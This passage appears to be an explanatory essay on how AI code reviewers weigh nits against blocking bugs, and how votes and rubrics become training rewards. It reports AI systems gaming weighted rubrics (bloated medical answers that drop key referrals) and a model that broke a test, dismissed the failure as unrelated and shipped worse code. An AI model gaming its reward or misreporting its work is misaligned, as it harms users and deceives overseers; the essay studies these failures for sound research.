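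| Priority | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P0 | Drop everything to fix it |
| P1 | Urgent, for the next cycle |
| P2 | Normal, to fix eventually |
| P3 | Nice to have |

According to the same documentation, Codex calls a patch incorrect if it finds at least one blocking issue, usually a P0 or P1, and ignores style, formatting and nits. Human reviewers use the same rule. But in OpenAI's output format, the verdict is a separate field that Codex fills in itself, so the format allows Codex to list a P1 issue and still call the patch correct.

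According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, Codex posts only P0 and P1 issues on GitHub. If the wrong notice period were a P1 and the small flaws were P3s, Codex would post the same single comment on B and C and nothing on A.

Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code reports bugs and nits but never approves or blocks a pull request. Anthropic's *Code Review* lists three tags: "Important" for a bug that should be fixed before merging, "Nit" for a minor issue worth fixing but not blocking, and "Pre-existing" for a bug that predates the change. The reviewer also gives the number of findings under each tag in machine-readable form, so a company can write its own rule for blocking changes. The company could treat a single Important finding as a veto, but it could just as easily set a limit on nits.

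Companies can also redefine the labels, so a typo marked urgent in one project could go unmentioned in another. Anthropic's reviewer treats violations of a project's general instructions as nits unless the project raises them to Important. OpenAI suggests the instruction "Treat typos in docs as P1" for teams that want Codex to flag typos.

Such instructions can have a large effect. In *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, Srikanth (2026) reports that Codex caught 98% of the violations OpenAI wanted it to find when it had the project's rules, and 58.3% without them. He adds that Codex is still an extra reviewer, and that enforcement depends on tests and required approvals.

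Other AI reviewers also sort or filter their comments. The review prompt for Skia, a graphics software project, asks for a summary under the headings Critical, Suggestions and Nits, followed by an LGTM value of true or false. The system in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) scores its comments for qualities such as nitpicking and severity, discards those with low scores and keeps only the top few.

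Anthropic suggests listing at most five nits in a review and giving only a count of the rest. Answer A's review would then open with "No blocking issues", list five nits, and mention that there is one more. Anthropic also suggests withholding new nits after the first review, so that a one-line fix doesn't go through seven rounds of review over style.

### Why a reviewer might withhold a correct nit

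A comment can be correct and still not be worth making. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) give OpenAI's formula for the value of a comment:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a nit is 90% likely to be correct and would save one minute if it is. Checking it takes two minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. The expected saving is 0.9 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.6 minutes, so the reviewer should say nothing. Now suppose a suspected bug is 50% likely to be real and catching it would save an hour. Even if checking it takes ten minutes, the expected saving is 30 − 10 − 2.5 = 17.5 minutes.

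The formula measures the value of a comment, not how much the flaw should count against the code. The nit in this example is probably a real flaw, so code can have small flaws even when a reviewer mentions none.

### What reviewers comment on

Most review comments don't concern bugs. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) cites a study in which 75% of comments related to maintainability, meaning how easy the code is to read and change, and 25% to how the program works. Maintainability comments aren't necessarily nits, because some concern the structure of the code, and a badly structured program can cause trouble for years.

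Programmers do seem to value comments about bugs more. In a survey that the same paper cites, they ranked comments on functional defects, validation, logic, interfaces and the choice of solution as the five most useful kinds, ahead of comments on documentation, code organization and visual layout.

Some comments are plainly about taste. *How Do Developers Use Code Suggestions in Pull Request Reviews?* (2025) quotes a reviewer who asked for a formatting change because "I personally prefer identifiers to be monospaced". Under Google's guidelines, this request would be a nit.

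AI may be changing which comments people write. For *Level Up!*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of the 322 who answered questions about changes in reviewing, 71% agreed that their own reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees explained that AI can clear up many low-level problems first.

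Some interviewees also felt freer to nitpick because authors often use an AI agent to handle comments. In the survey, 31% agreed that authors now take comments less personally and 12% disagreed. If reviewers used to withhold small criticisms out of politeness, more nits could reflect a change in manners rather than worse code.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that AI agents wrote 71.58% of 39,122 review comments on AI-written pull requests in popular projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research finding that reviews of such pull requests focus more on style than on deeper concerns. That research examined AI reviewers, so it doesn't contradict the developers who reported that their own reviews had shifted from style toward deeper concerns.

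### Which comments lead to changes

Trębacz and colleagues report that when OpenAI's reviewer comments on a change, the author revises the code in 52.7% of cases. The figure was 53% for code written by people and 46% for code generated entirely by Codex. OpenAI built this reviewer to avoid unimportant comments, so authors would probably act on a smaller share of its comments if it also posted every nit.

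In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) classed 71% of AI comments in 342 open-source Python projects as useful (37,512 of 53,086). But a comment counted as useful if a person had marked the discussion as resolved, which someone can do without changing any code. An earlier study they cite found that 60–70% of AI comments were left unresolved, so the rate seems to depend heavily on the tool and the project.

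The best predictor of whether developers resolved a comment was whether it included a code suggestion they could apply directly. They were less likely to act on long and complex comments. Developers may therefore be more likely to act on a ready-made fix for a typo than on an accurate explanation of a design problem that would take a week to correct.

This also makes it hard to compare AI reviewers with people. In the data for *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 56.6% of the review conversations started by AI agents contained a code suggestion, compared with 20.8% of those started by people. If code authors acted on more of the AI's comments, that might be because those comments were easier to act on.

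When Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments, the most common explanations were that the AI's suggestion was wrong or that the developer had chosen the design deliberately. These discussions may be unusual, because only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received a reply. Developers may have ignored many of the others because they were too trivial to discuss.

### When nits delay a change anyway

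The objection to the nit convention is that authors often feel obliged to fix nits anyway, because the reviewer controls the approval and ignoring a colleague's request can seem rude. Google warns that without labels, authors may read every comment as mandatory. But it also defines a nit as something the author technically should do, which may not reassure them much. Labels make the reviewer's intention clear, but the author still has to believe that approval doesn't depend on the nits.

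Nits don't affect the verdict, but they delay approval if authors fix them before asking for it. Chromium estimates that one round of review can take up to 24 hours when the author and reviewer are in different time zones. Three rounds over minor wording could therefore delay a correct change by three days.

Research on these delays is less specific. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of earlier work, cites a study that classified 44.47% of comments as not useful and reports that merges take longer as such comments accumulate. This doesn't measure the effect of nits, because a comment can also be useless if it is wrong or confusing, and a nit can be useful.

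It is even less clear whether many small comments make a change less likely to be merged at all. Studies summarized in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* disagree on whether reviewers accept AI-written changes more or less often than human ones, although many of them use the same dataset. These conflicting results on overall acceptance would make the effect of nits hard to isolate.

Fixing a minor point can also do harm. The AI company Imbue (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus wrote a correct patch and an AI reviewer's only comment was a request for extra tests. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet, added the tests but also rewrote the code that rounds numbers, which broke an existing test. Sonnet dismissed the failure as unrelated and shipped the result, which was worse than the original patch.

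### What review records would teach a model

Companies have large archives of code reviews, which could serve as training data for a reward model or an AI reviewer. What a model learned would depend on which part of the record the developers used. For the lease summaries, the three simplest records would look like this:

| Record | A | B | C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Yes | No | No | A, then B and C tied |
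| Number of comments | 6 | 1 | 7 | B, A, C |
| Blocking comments, nits | 0, 6 | 1, 0 | 1, 6 | Depends on the combining rule |

An approval doesn't show whether the code has nits, so a model trained only on approvals wouldn't learn to prefer a flawless summary to A, or B to C. If reviewers approve code without reading it carefully, the model would also learn to tolerate serious flaws. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites research that found no comments on 64.7% of pull requests and other work that classified 14% of reviews as shallow. Some of those pull requests without comments were presumably fine, but an approval alone doesn't show which ones.

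Developers would also have to match each approval to the right version of the code. If a reviewer gives A an LGTM with nits, the approved version still contains all six small flaws. If the author feels obliged to fix them before approval and does so, the reviewer approves a clean version, and the record looks as if the nits had blocked the earlier one.

Counting comments, by contrast, treats a typo and a wrong notice period as equally bad, so it ranks B above A and gives a poor score to any code with many trivial comments. It also gives the best score to code that nobody has reviewed. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 61.38% of the AI-written pull requests had no recorded review, though someone may have read them without leaving a comment.

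Labelled comments preserve the distinction, so developers can later choose a rule for combining them. A lexicographic rule would rank the answers A, B, C. But this works only if reviewers label honestly. They may call a bug a nit out of politeness, or mark a personal preference as blocking out of stubbornness. Reviewers who follow Google's guidelines also use "Nit:" for educational tips, so deducting a point for every nit could penalize code for a comment meant only to teach its author.

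Labels from AI reviewers need similar care. If one project treats typos as P1 and another ignores them, the same text would get different labels, and P1 would have no consistent meaning in their combined records. Limits on nits also remove information. Under Anthropic's suggested cap, a file with six nits and a file with sixty would both show five comments, so the developers would need the count in the summary to tell them apart. Codex's reviews on GitHub would include no minor flaws unless a project had asked for them.

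Developers could instead record whether the author acted on each comment, but this partly measures how easy the flaw was to fix. Correcting the typo in A would take seconds, while correcting B would require rereading the lease. A model trained on such records might learn to give typos more weight than errors like B's. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* counts a suggestion as adopted if a later edit in the same pull request changed the exact line, so it would include edits made for other reasons and miss fixes made elsewhere in the code. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) adds that a useful comment may lead to an incomplete repair, or to one that someone later reverses.

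Some ratings apply to the review comment rather than the code. Anthropic puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on its code reviewer's comments and uses the responses to tune the reviewer. A thumbs-down on a nit may mean only that the nit wasn't worth mentioning, so it isn't a reliable way to score the code.

Before training, the system in *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) uses a model to assess old human review comments, including whether they look like nits, and to rewrite the good ones as an AI assistant's explanations. If this screening removes nits, an AI reviewer trained on the remaining comments may learn not to mention small flaws, but it won't learn how much they should count.

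Trębacz and colleagues argue that the checks used to train a coding model should differ from the reviewer that people see. OpenAI accepts more false alarms in training to catch as many mistakes as possible, but lets the deployed reviewer miss some problems so that people will trust its comments. They warn that a coding model trained too hard to pass its automated checks may become overly cautious or stylized.

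## How the weighting enters the reward signal

A reward model turns raters' votes into numbers that depend mostly on how often raters agree, which isn't the same as how much a flaw matters. Developers can try to correct for this, or they can write the weights into a rubric instead of using votes. But an AI trained on a rubric tends to earn the points that are easiest to get.

### From votes to rewards

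Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating the strength of competitors from paired contests. If answers X and Y have rewards r(X) and r(Y), then

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(X) − r(Y))))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer with a lead of 1 wins 73% of the time, and one with a lead of 2 wins 88%. Rearranging the formula gives the difference in reward that corresponds to a preference rate p:

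r(X) − r(Y) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Developers train the reward model to give high probabilities to the raters' choices. With enough votes on similar pairs, the difference in reward settles near this value.

The same formula converts the preference rates that Li and colleagues estimated from Chatbot Arena votes. People's 62.86% preference for answers with fewer severe errors, for example, becomes ln(0.6286 / 0.3714), or 0.53. These are all the differences in reward:

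| Answer with fewer | People | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Moderate errors | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Severe errors | 0.53 | 1.16 |

A reward model that reproduced these users' preferences would add about half a point to an answer's score for having fewer severe errors and almost nothing for having fewer minor ones.

The regression didn't account for how many more errors the worse answer had, so these differences don't measure the effect of a single error. The rates are also averages over very different requests. When users asked for advice, for example, rich information, length and good formatting each helped an answer more than having few errors of any severity.

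The Bradley–Terry model can't fully represent a veto. If every rater rejects any summary with a wrong notice period, p is 1 and the formula gives an infinite difference in reward. A trained reward model will learn a large but finite difference, so enough other advantages could still outweigh the error.

### Agreement isn't importance

Suppose raters compare two lease summaries that differ only in one typo. The typo is easy to see, so 95% prefer the clean version. Other raters compare two summaries that differ only in the notice period. Most of them don't check the lease, and only 63% prefer the correct version. The reward differences are 2.94 for the typo and 0.53 for the notice period. The reward model would treat the typo as more than five times as bad as the wrong notice period, even if every rater would say the notice period was the worse error when asked.

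Real pairs usually differ in many ways at once, so a typo rarely makes votes this one-sided. But the second half of the example is realistic, since the crowd workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues missed most factual errors.

A 63% vote also doesn't show whether raters missed an error or thought it unimportant. All of them might have spotted the wrong notice period and cared about it only slightly. Or 26% might have spotted it and always rejected the answer, while the other 74% chose at random (26% + 37% = 63%).

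A single vote contains even less information. One rater may reject answer C for its notice period and another for its clumsy heading, but both votes record only that C lost. The reward model has to infer the reasons from many comparisons, and it may learn to reward a trait that merely tends to accompany good answers. In the data of Hosking and colleagues, overall quality ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive a text sounded. They also found that Llama 2 sounded more assertive than other models at the same quality rating, and it is the only model in that experiment that they describe as trained on a large amount of human preference data. They call this evidence preliminary, and it concerns a single model from 2023, but the result is what we would expect if a confident tone wins votes.

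### Why training fixes cheap flaws first

Training changes the AI's behavior fastest where reward is easiest to gain. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the AI write several answers to the same question, then makes the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. If every answer has the same flaw, comparing them gives no information about how to avoid it.

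A simple model shows the effect. Suppose the AI avoids a certain flaw with probability p, and avoiding it is worth w points. If training adjusts the log-odds of avoiding the flaw, the expected reward rises at a rate of

w × p × (1 − p)

This example uses MQM's weights of 1 for a minor flaw and 5 for a major one. The AI avoids each minor flaw half the time but gets the notice period right in 2% of its summaries, because that requires reading two clauses of the lease together.

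| Improvement | Weight | Current success rate | Push from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid one minor flaw | 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Avoid all six minor flaws | 1 each | 50% each | 1.50 |
| Get the notice period right | 5 | 2% | 0.10 |

The push to fix a single typo is two and a half times as strong as the push to fix the notice period, although the typo has a fifth of the weight. The notice period would need a weight of about 77 for the push to fix it to match the push to fix all six minor flaws combined.

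In this model, training eventually addresses the serious flaw. Once the AI avoids each minor flaw 99% of the time, avoiding them more often adds little reward, and the notice period has more influence on training. This may not happen in practice if developers stop training early or if the AI keeps finding new small things to improve. So even an exchange rate that describes raters' judgments perfectly can produce an AI that gives polished answers with serious errors.

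### Margins, separate rewards and constraints

One remedy is to record how much better the preferred answer was. Developers can then require a larger gap in reward, called a margin (m), for pairs where the difference was serious. Training minimizes

−ln P, where P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser) − m)))

With m = 0, this is the ordinary method. If developers set m to 2 for every pair that differs in a critical flaw, the same 63% vote for the correct notice period produces a reward difference of about 1.7 instead of 0.53. But the margin amplifies whatever the majority chose, so if only 37% of raters prefer the correct summary because the others missed the error, the reward model scores the wrong one higher by about 1.7.

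Another option is to train a separate reward model for each quality. Raters say which lease summary is more accurate and, separately, which is better written. Developers then choose the weights themselves:

total reward = w₁ × accuracy reward + w₂ × writing reward

This separates the reasons for a preference, but equal weights won't necessarily make the two qualities count equally. In the earlier example, the typo was worth 2.94 on one scale and the notice period 0.53 on the other, so accuracy would need more than five times the weight of the other quality for the two flaws to count equally. Raters also have to be able to judge accuracy separately, which the crowd workers studied by Wu and Aji struggled to do.

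A constraint sets a limit instead of a price. Developers might look for the most helpful AI that gives a wrong deadline in at most 1% of its summaries. They can do this by training on

helpfulness − λ × (share of summaries with a wrong deadline − 0.01)

and raising λ for as long as the share is above 1%. Here λ is an exchange rate that adjusts itself, so developers don't have to guess it in advance. But the limit applies to the average, and a single summary can still contain a wrong deadline. The method also needs a reliable way to detect wrong deadlines, which is the thing raters are bad at.

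### HealthBench's positive and negative points

A rubric states the weights openly, and an AI judge checks an answer against each criterion. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known example. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or as little as −10 if it describes something an answer should avoid. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the calculation:

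score = points for all criteria the answer meets / total of the positive points

Under the grading prompt reproduced in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), the judge should generally count a criterion with several parts as met only if all of them hold. A criterion with negative points counts as met when the answer has the flaw it describes.

Here is how an invented rubric of this kind would score the three lease summaries:

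| Criterion | Points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the lease requires three months' notice | 10 | Yes | No | No |
| States the rent and when it is due | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the deposit | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is clearly written | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Gives a wrong notice period | −10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | **18/20 = 0.90** | **0/20 = 0** | **−2/20 = −0.10** |

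Giving the wrong notice period lowers B's score by 20 points, because B misses the points for the right one and also receives the penalty. A single conversation can score below zero, as C does, although HealthBench's overall score can't.

*ClinConsensus* describes this scoring as compensatory, with no minimum an answer must reach. Suppose the rubric also offered 40 points for details about parking, pets and repairs. If B covered all of them and A covered none, B would score 0.67 and A 0.30. The penalty for the wrong notice period would be as large as before, but the points B gained for these details would make up for it.

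### Rubrics as training rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model instead of only testing it. An AI wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, working from a reference answer, and labeled each one by importance. Gunjal and colleagues then gave the labels fixed weights:

- Essential: 1.0
- Pitfall (a common mistake to avoid): 0.9
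- Important: 0.7
- Optional: 0.3

Under the instructions for writing the medical rubrics, an answer is invalid if it lacks an essential fact. The reward formula penalizes such an answer far less. It adds up the weights of the criteria the answer meets and divides by the total weight of all the criteria, so meeting four optional criteria adds more to the reward than meeting one essential criterion. The medical rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average, about 31% of them essential. With a typical mix of labels, an answer that misses one essential criterion and meets all the others still gets about 82% of the full reward.

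Gunjal and colleagues compared this formula with a simpler approach, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with each. The single score gave the best results overall, and they conclude that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle", but the formula lets developers see exactly why an answer received its reward.

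They also tested how much the importance labels helped. A model trained with labeled rubrics scored 37.2% on a HealthBench sample, and one trained without the labels scored 38.8%. Training on the essential criteria alone gave 34.9%. Including the minor criteria therefore seems to have helped, but labeling them as minor doesn't seem to have. The differences are small and reported without a margin of error. HealthBench also scores answers by adding up points, so it may favor models that learned to cover as many criteria as possible.

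The weights in a rubric may not be the ones that take effect, either. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that score how confident they are that an answer meets each criterion. They define a criterion's gain as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. The effective weight is then

written weight × gain

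Suppose the notice period has a weight of 5 but a gain of only 2, because the judge's confidence on it is low. Typos have a weight of 1 but a gain of 20, because its confidence on them is high. Multiplying weight by gain gives effective weights of 10 and 20, so typos count twice as much as the notice period. With Mistral-7B as the judge, gains in one dataset averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so criteria with equal written weights often had quite different effects.

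Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain made the rankings worse. The share of answer groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale the scores. This happened partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's random errors on that criterion. Limiting how far any one criterion could separate two answers worked better. However, Fan and colleagues counted a ranking as correct if answers that met more criteria came higher, so they didn't test whether either method gets important criteria right.

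### How an AI buys back a serious failure

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that a weighted sum can go wrong. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score on detailed criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician criteria not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

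Training on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case. One criterion was that the referral shouldn't be buried in a long text.

The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and found that the reward favored this behavior. Naming one more relevant item, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, while a harmless paraphrase changed it by about 1. An AI could therefore drop the key advice, mention one extra item and still receive a much higher reward.

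The researchers then tried several other rewards. Some of them kept the criteria word for word and changed only the combining rule:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
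| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Changing the weights didn't help, though the researchers report only one alternative set. Changing the rule for combining criteria recovered between a third and two-fifths of the lost appropriateness. ProRubric, the paper's own method, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. The AI gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in that group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care.

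ProRubric did about as well with partial credit, so strictness doesn't seem to explain the difference. In all the better rewards, no criterion earned points by itself. The judge's overall score did as well as ProRubric, and it had also beaten the fixed formula in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues.

None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to its original level. They still add the groups' scores together, so an answer can make up for failing one group by doing well in another. An AI judge, not clinicians, assigned all the scores. In similar tests, training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness in medicine, science and dialogue but raised it by 16 points in writing.

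Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the same reversal a few months earlier and explained it differently. They trained a model on medical rubrics with a fairly accurate judge. Three leading models compared its answers with those of the untrained model. These three preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers had become more complete (+1.07) but less factually correct (−0.85) and much less concise (−2.91).

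Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the criteria themselves put too much weight on what an answer includes. In a sample of the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts a good answer should include is easier than listing every way it could be wrong. In the lease example, a rubric might give points for mentioning the notice period, the deposit and the rent, but have no criterion that penalizes a false sentence about subletting.

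The two explanations are compatible. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that the combining rule matters even when the criteria stay the same, but changing the rule recovered well under half of the loss. Missing penalties could account for some of the rest.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the same criteria and weighted sum but randomly removes some criteria at each training step, so an AI can't rely on a fixed template to collect points. If the removal is uniform, a trivial criterion is as likely to stay as an essential one, so the method doesn't change which flaws matter most.

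### Veto criteria in training

Several recent systems give some criteria a veto. *CARE* (2026) writes the rule as a product:

reward = weighted sum × s₁ × s₂ × …

Each s is 1 if the answer passes a veto criterion and 0 if it fails, so one failure reduces the whole reward to zero. *CARE* uses such criteria to block attempts to game the rubric. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, a confirmed pitfall cancels credit for both the final answer and the other criteria.

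Other systems use weaker versions. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, gives a rubric dimension a penalty score if the agent breaks a non-negotiable rule in that dimension. It then averages the dimensions, so good scores elsewhere can still make up for the violation. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) separates required criteria from those that can only raise the score or only lower it. But its instruction-following training treated every criterion as required, so that experiment didn't test whether the separation helps.

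In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. They trained a model on questions about images and compared it with one rewarded only for correct final answers. With three sets of training data, their model averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 across 15 benchmarks, while the other averaged 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4. They also changed how the judge checked each criterion and how they scaled the scores, so the zero-reward rule may account for little of the gain.

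A veto's main drawback is that it can leave the AI with nothing to learn from. Suppose the AI gets the notice period right in 2% of its summaries and writes eight summaries per question. In 85% of cases, all eight will be wrong and get a reward of zero, so GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from, even if some attempts are better than others. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) defends weighted sums for this reason, since partial credit puts bad, partial and nearly complete answers in a useful order early in training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran into the problem when it merged all of ProRubric's groups into one. In about two-thirds of the sets of attempts, every attempt then received the same reward, and coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5, although appropriateness held up.

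Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, tried a compromise. Some criteria make sense only if another one holds. There is little point in rewarding a lease summary for explaining how to give notice if it gets the notice period wrong. Lv and colleagues mark such dependencies in advance and reduce the credit for the dependent criterion:

credit = judge's score × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

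q is the estimated probability that the answer meets the underlying criterion, and λ is the share of credit that remains if it doesn't. λ is 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 where the dependent criterion wouldn't apply at all. If the judge scores the explanation 0.9 but estimates only a 0.1 probability that the notice period is right, a strong dependency cuts the credit from 0.9 to about 0.25.

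They trained two small models with each of three rules and averaged the results on medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Combining rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| No credit if the underlying criterion fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Reduced credit if the underlying criterion fails | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The strict rule did worse than adding everything up. Lv and colleagues argue that strict rules are brittle because one wrong verdict from the judge wipes out credit the answer deserved.

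*AdvancedIF* (2025) found the opposite when it trained a model to follow instructions. The model scored 58.1 when the reward was 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise, 53.6 when the reward was the share of criteria met, and 55.7 when it was an equal mix of the two. The most likely explanation is that the tests are scored differently, and a reward may do well partly because it resembles the test's scoring. As *AdvancedIF* notes, instruction-following benchmarks also check whether an answer meets all the requirements, whereas HealthBench, one of the three benchmarks Lv and colleagues used, gives partial credit.

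All-or-nothing scoring fails an answer that misses any criterion, trivial or essential, so it also isn't a veto specific to critical flaws. If "contains no typos" were on the list of criteria, answer A would get zero, the same as C.

Each added veto criterion makes it more likely that a judge's mistake will leave a flawless answer with no reward. Suppose the judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that an answer meets. With one veto criterion, 5% of flawless answers get no reward. With five, 23% get none, if the mistakes are independent. The judge can also pass criteria that an answer fails. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a judge gave credit that three stronger models unanimously rejected. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. Grouping criteria so that they must all hold creates more criteria with several parts.
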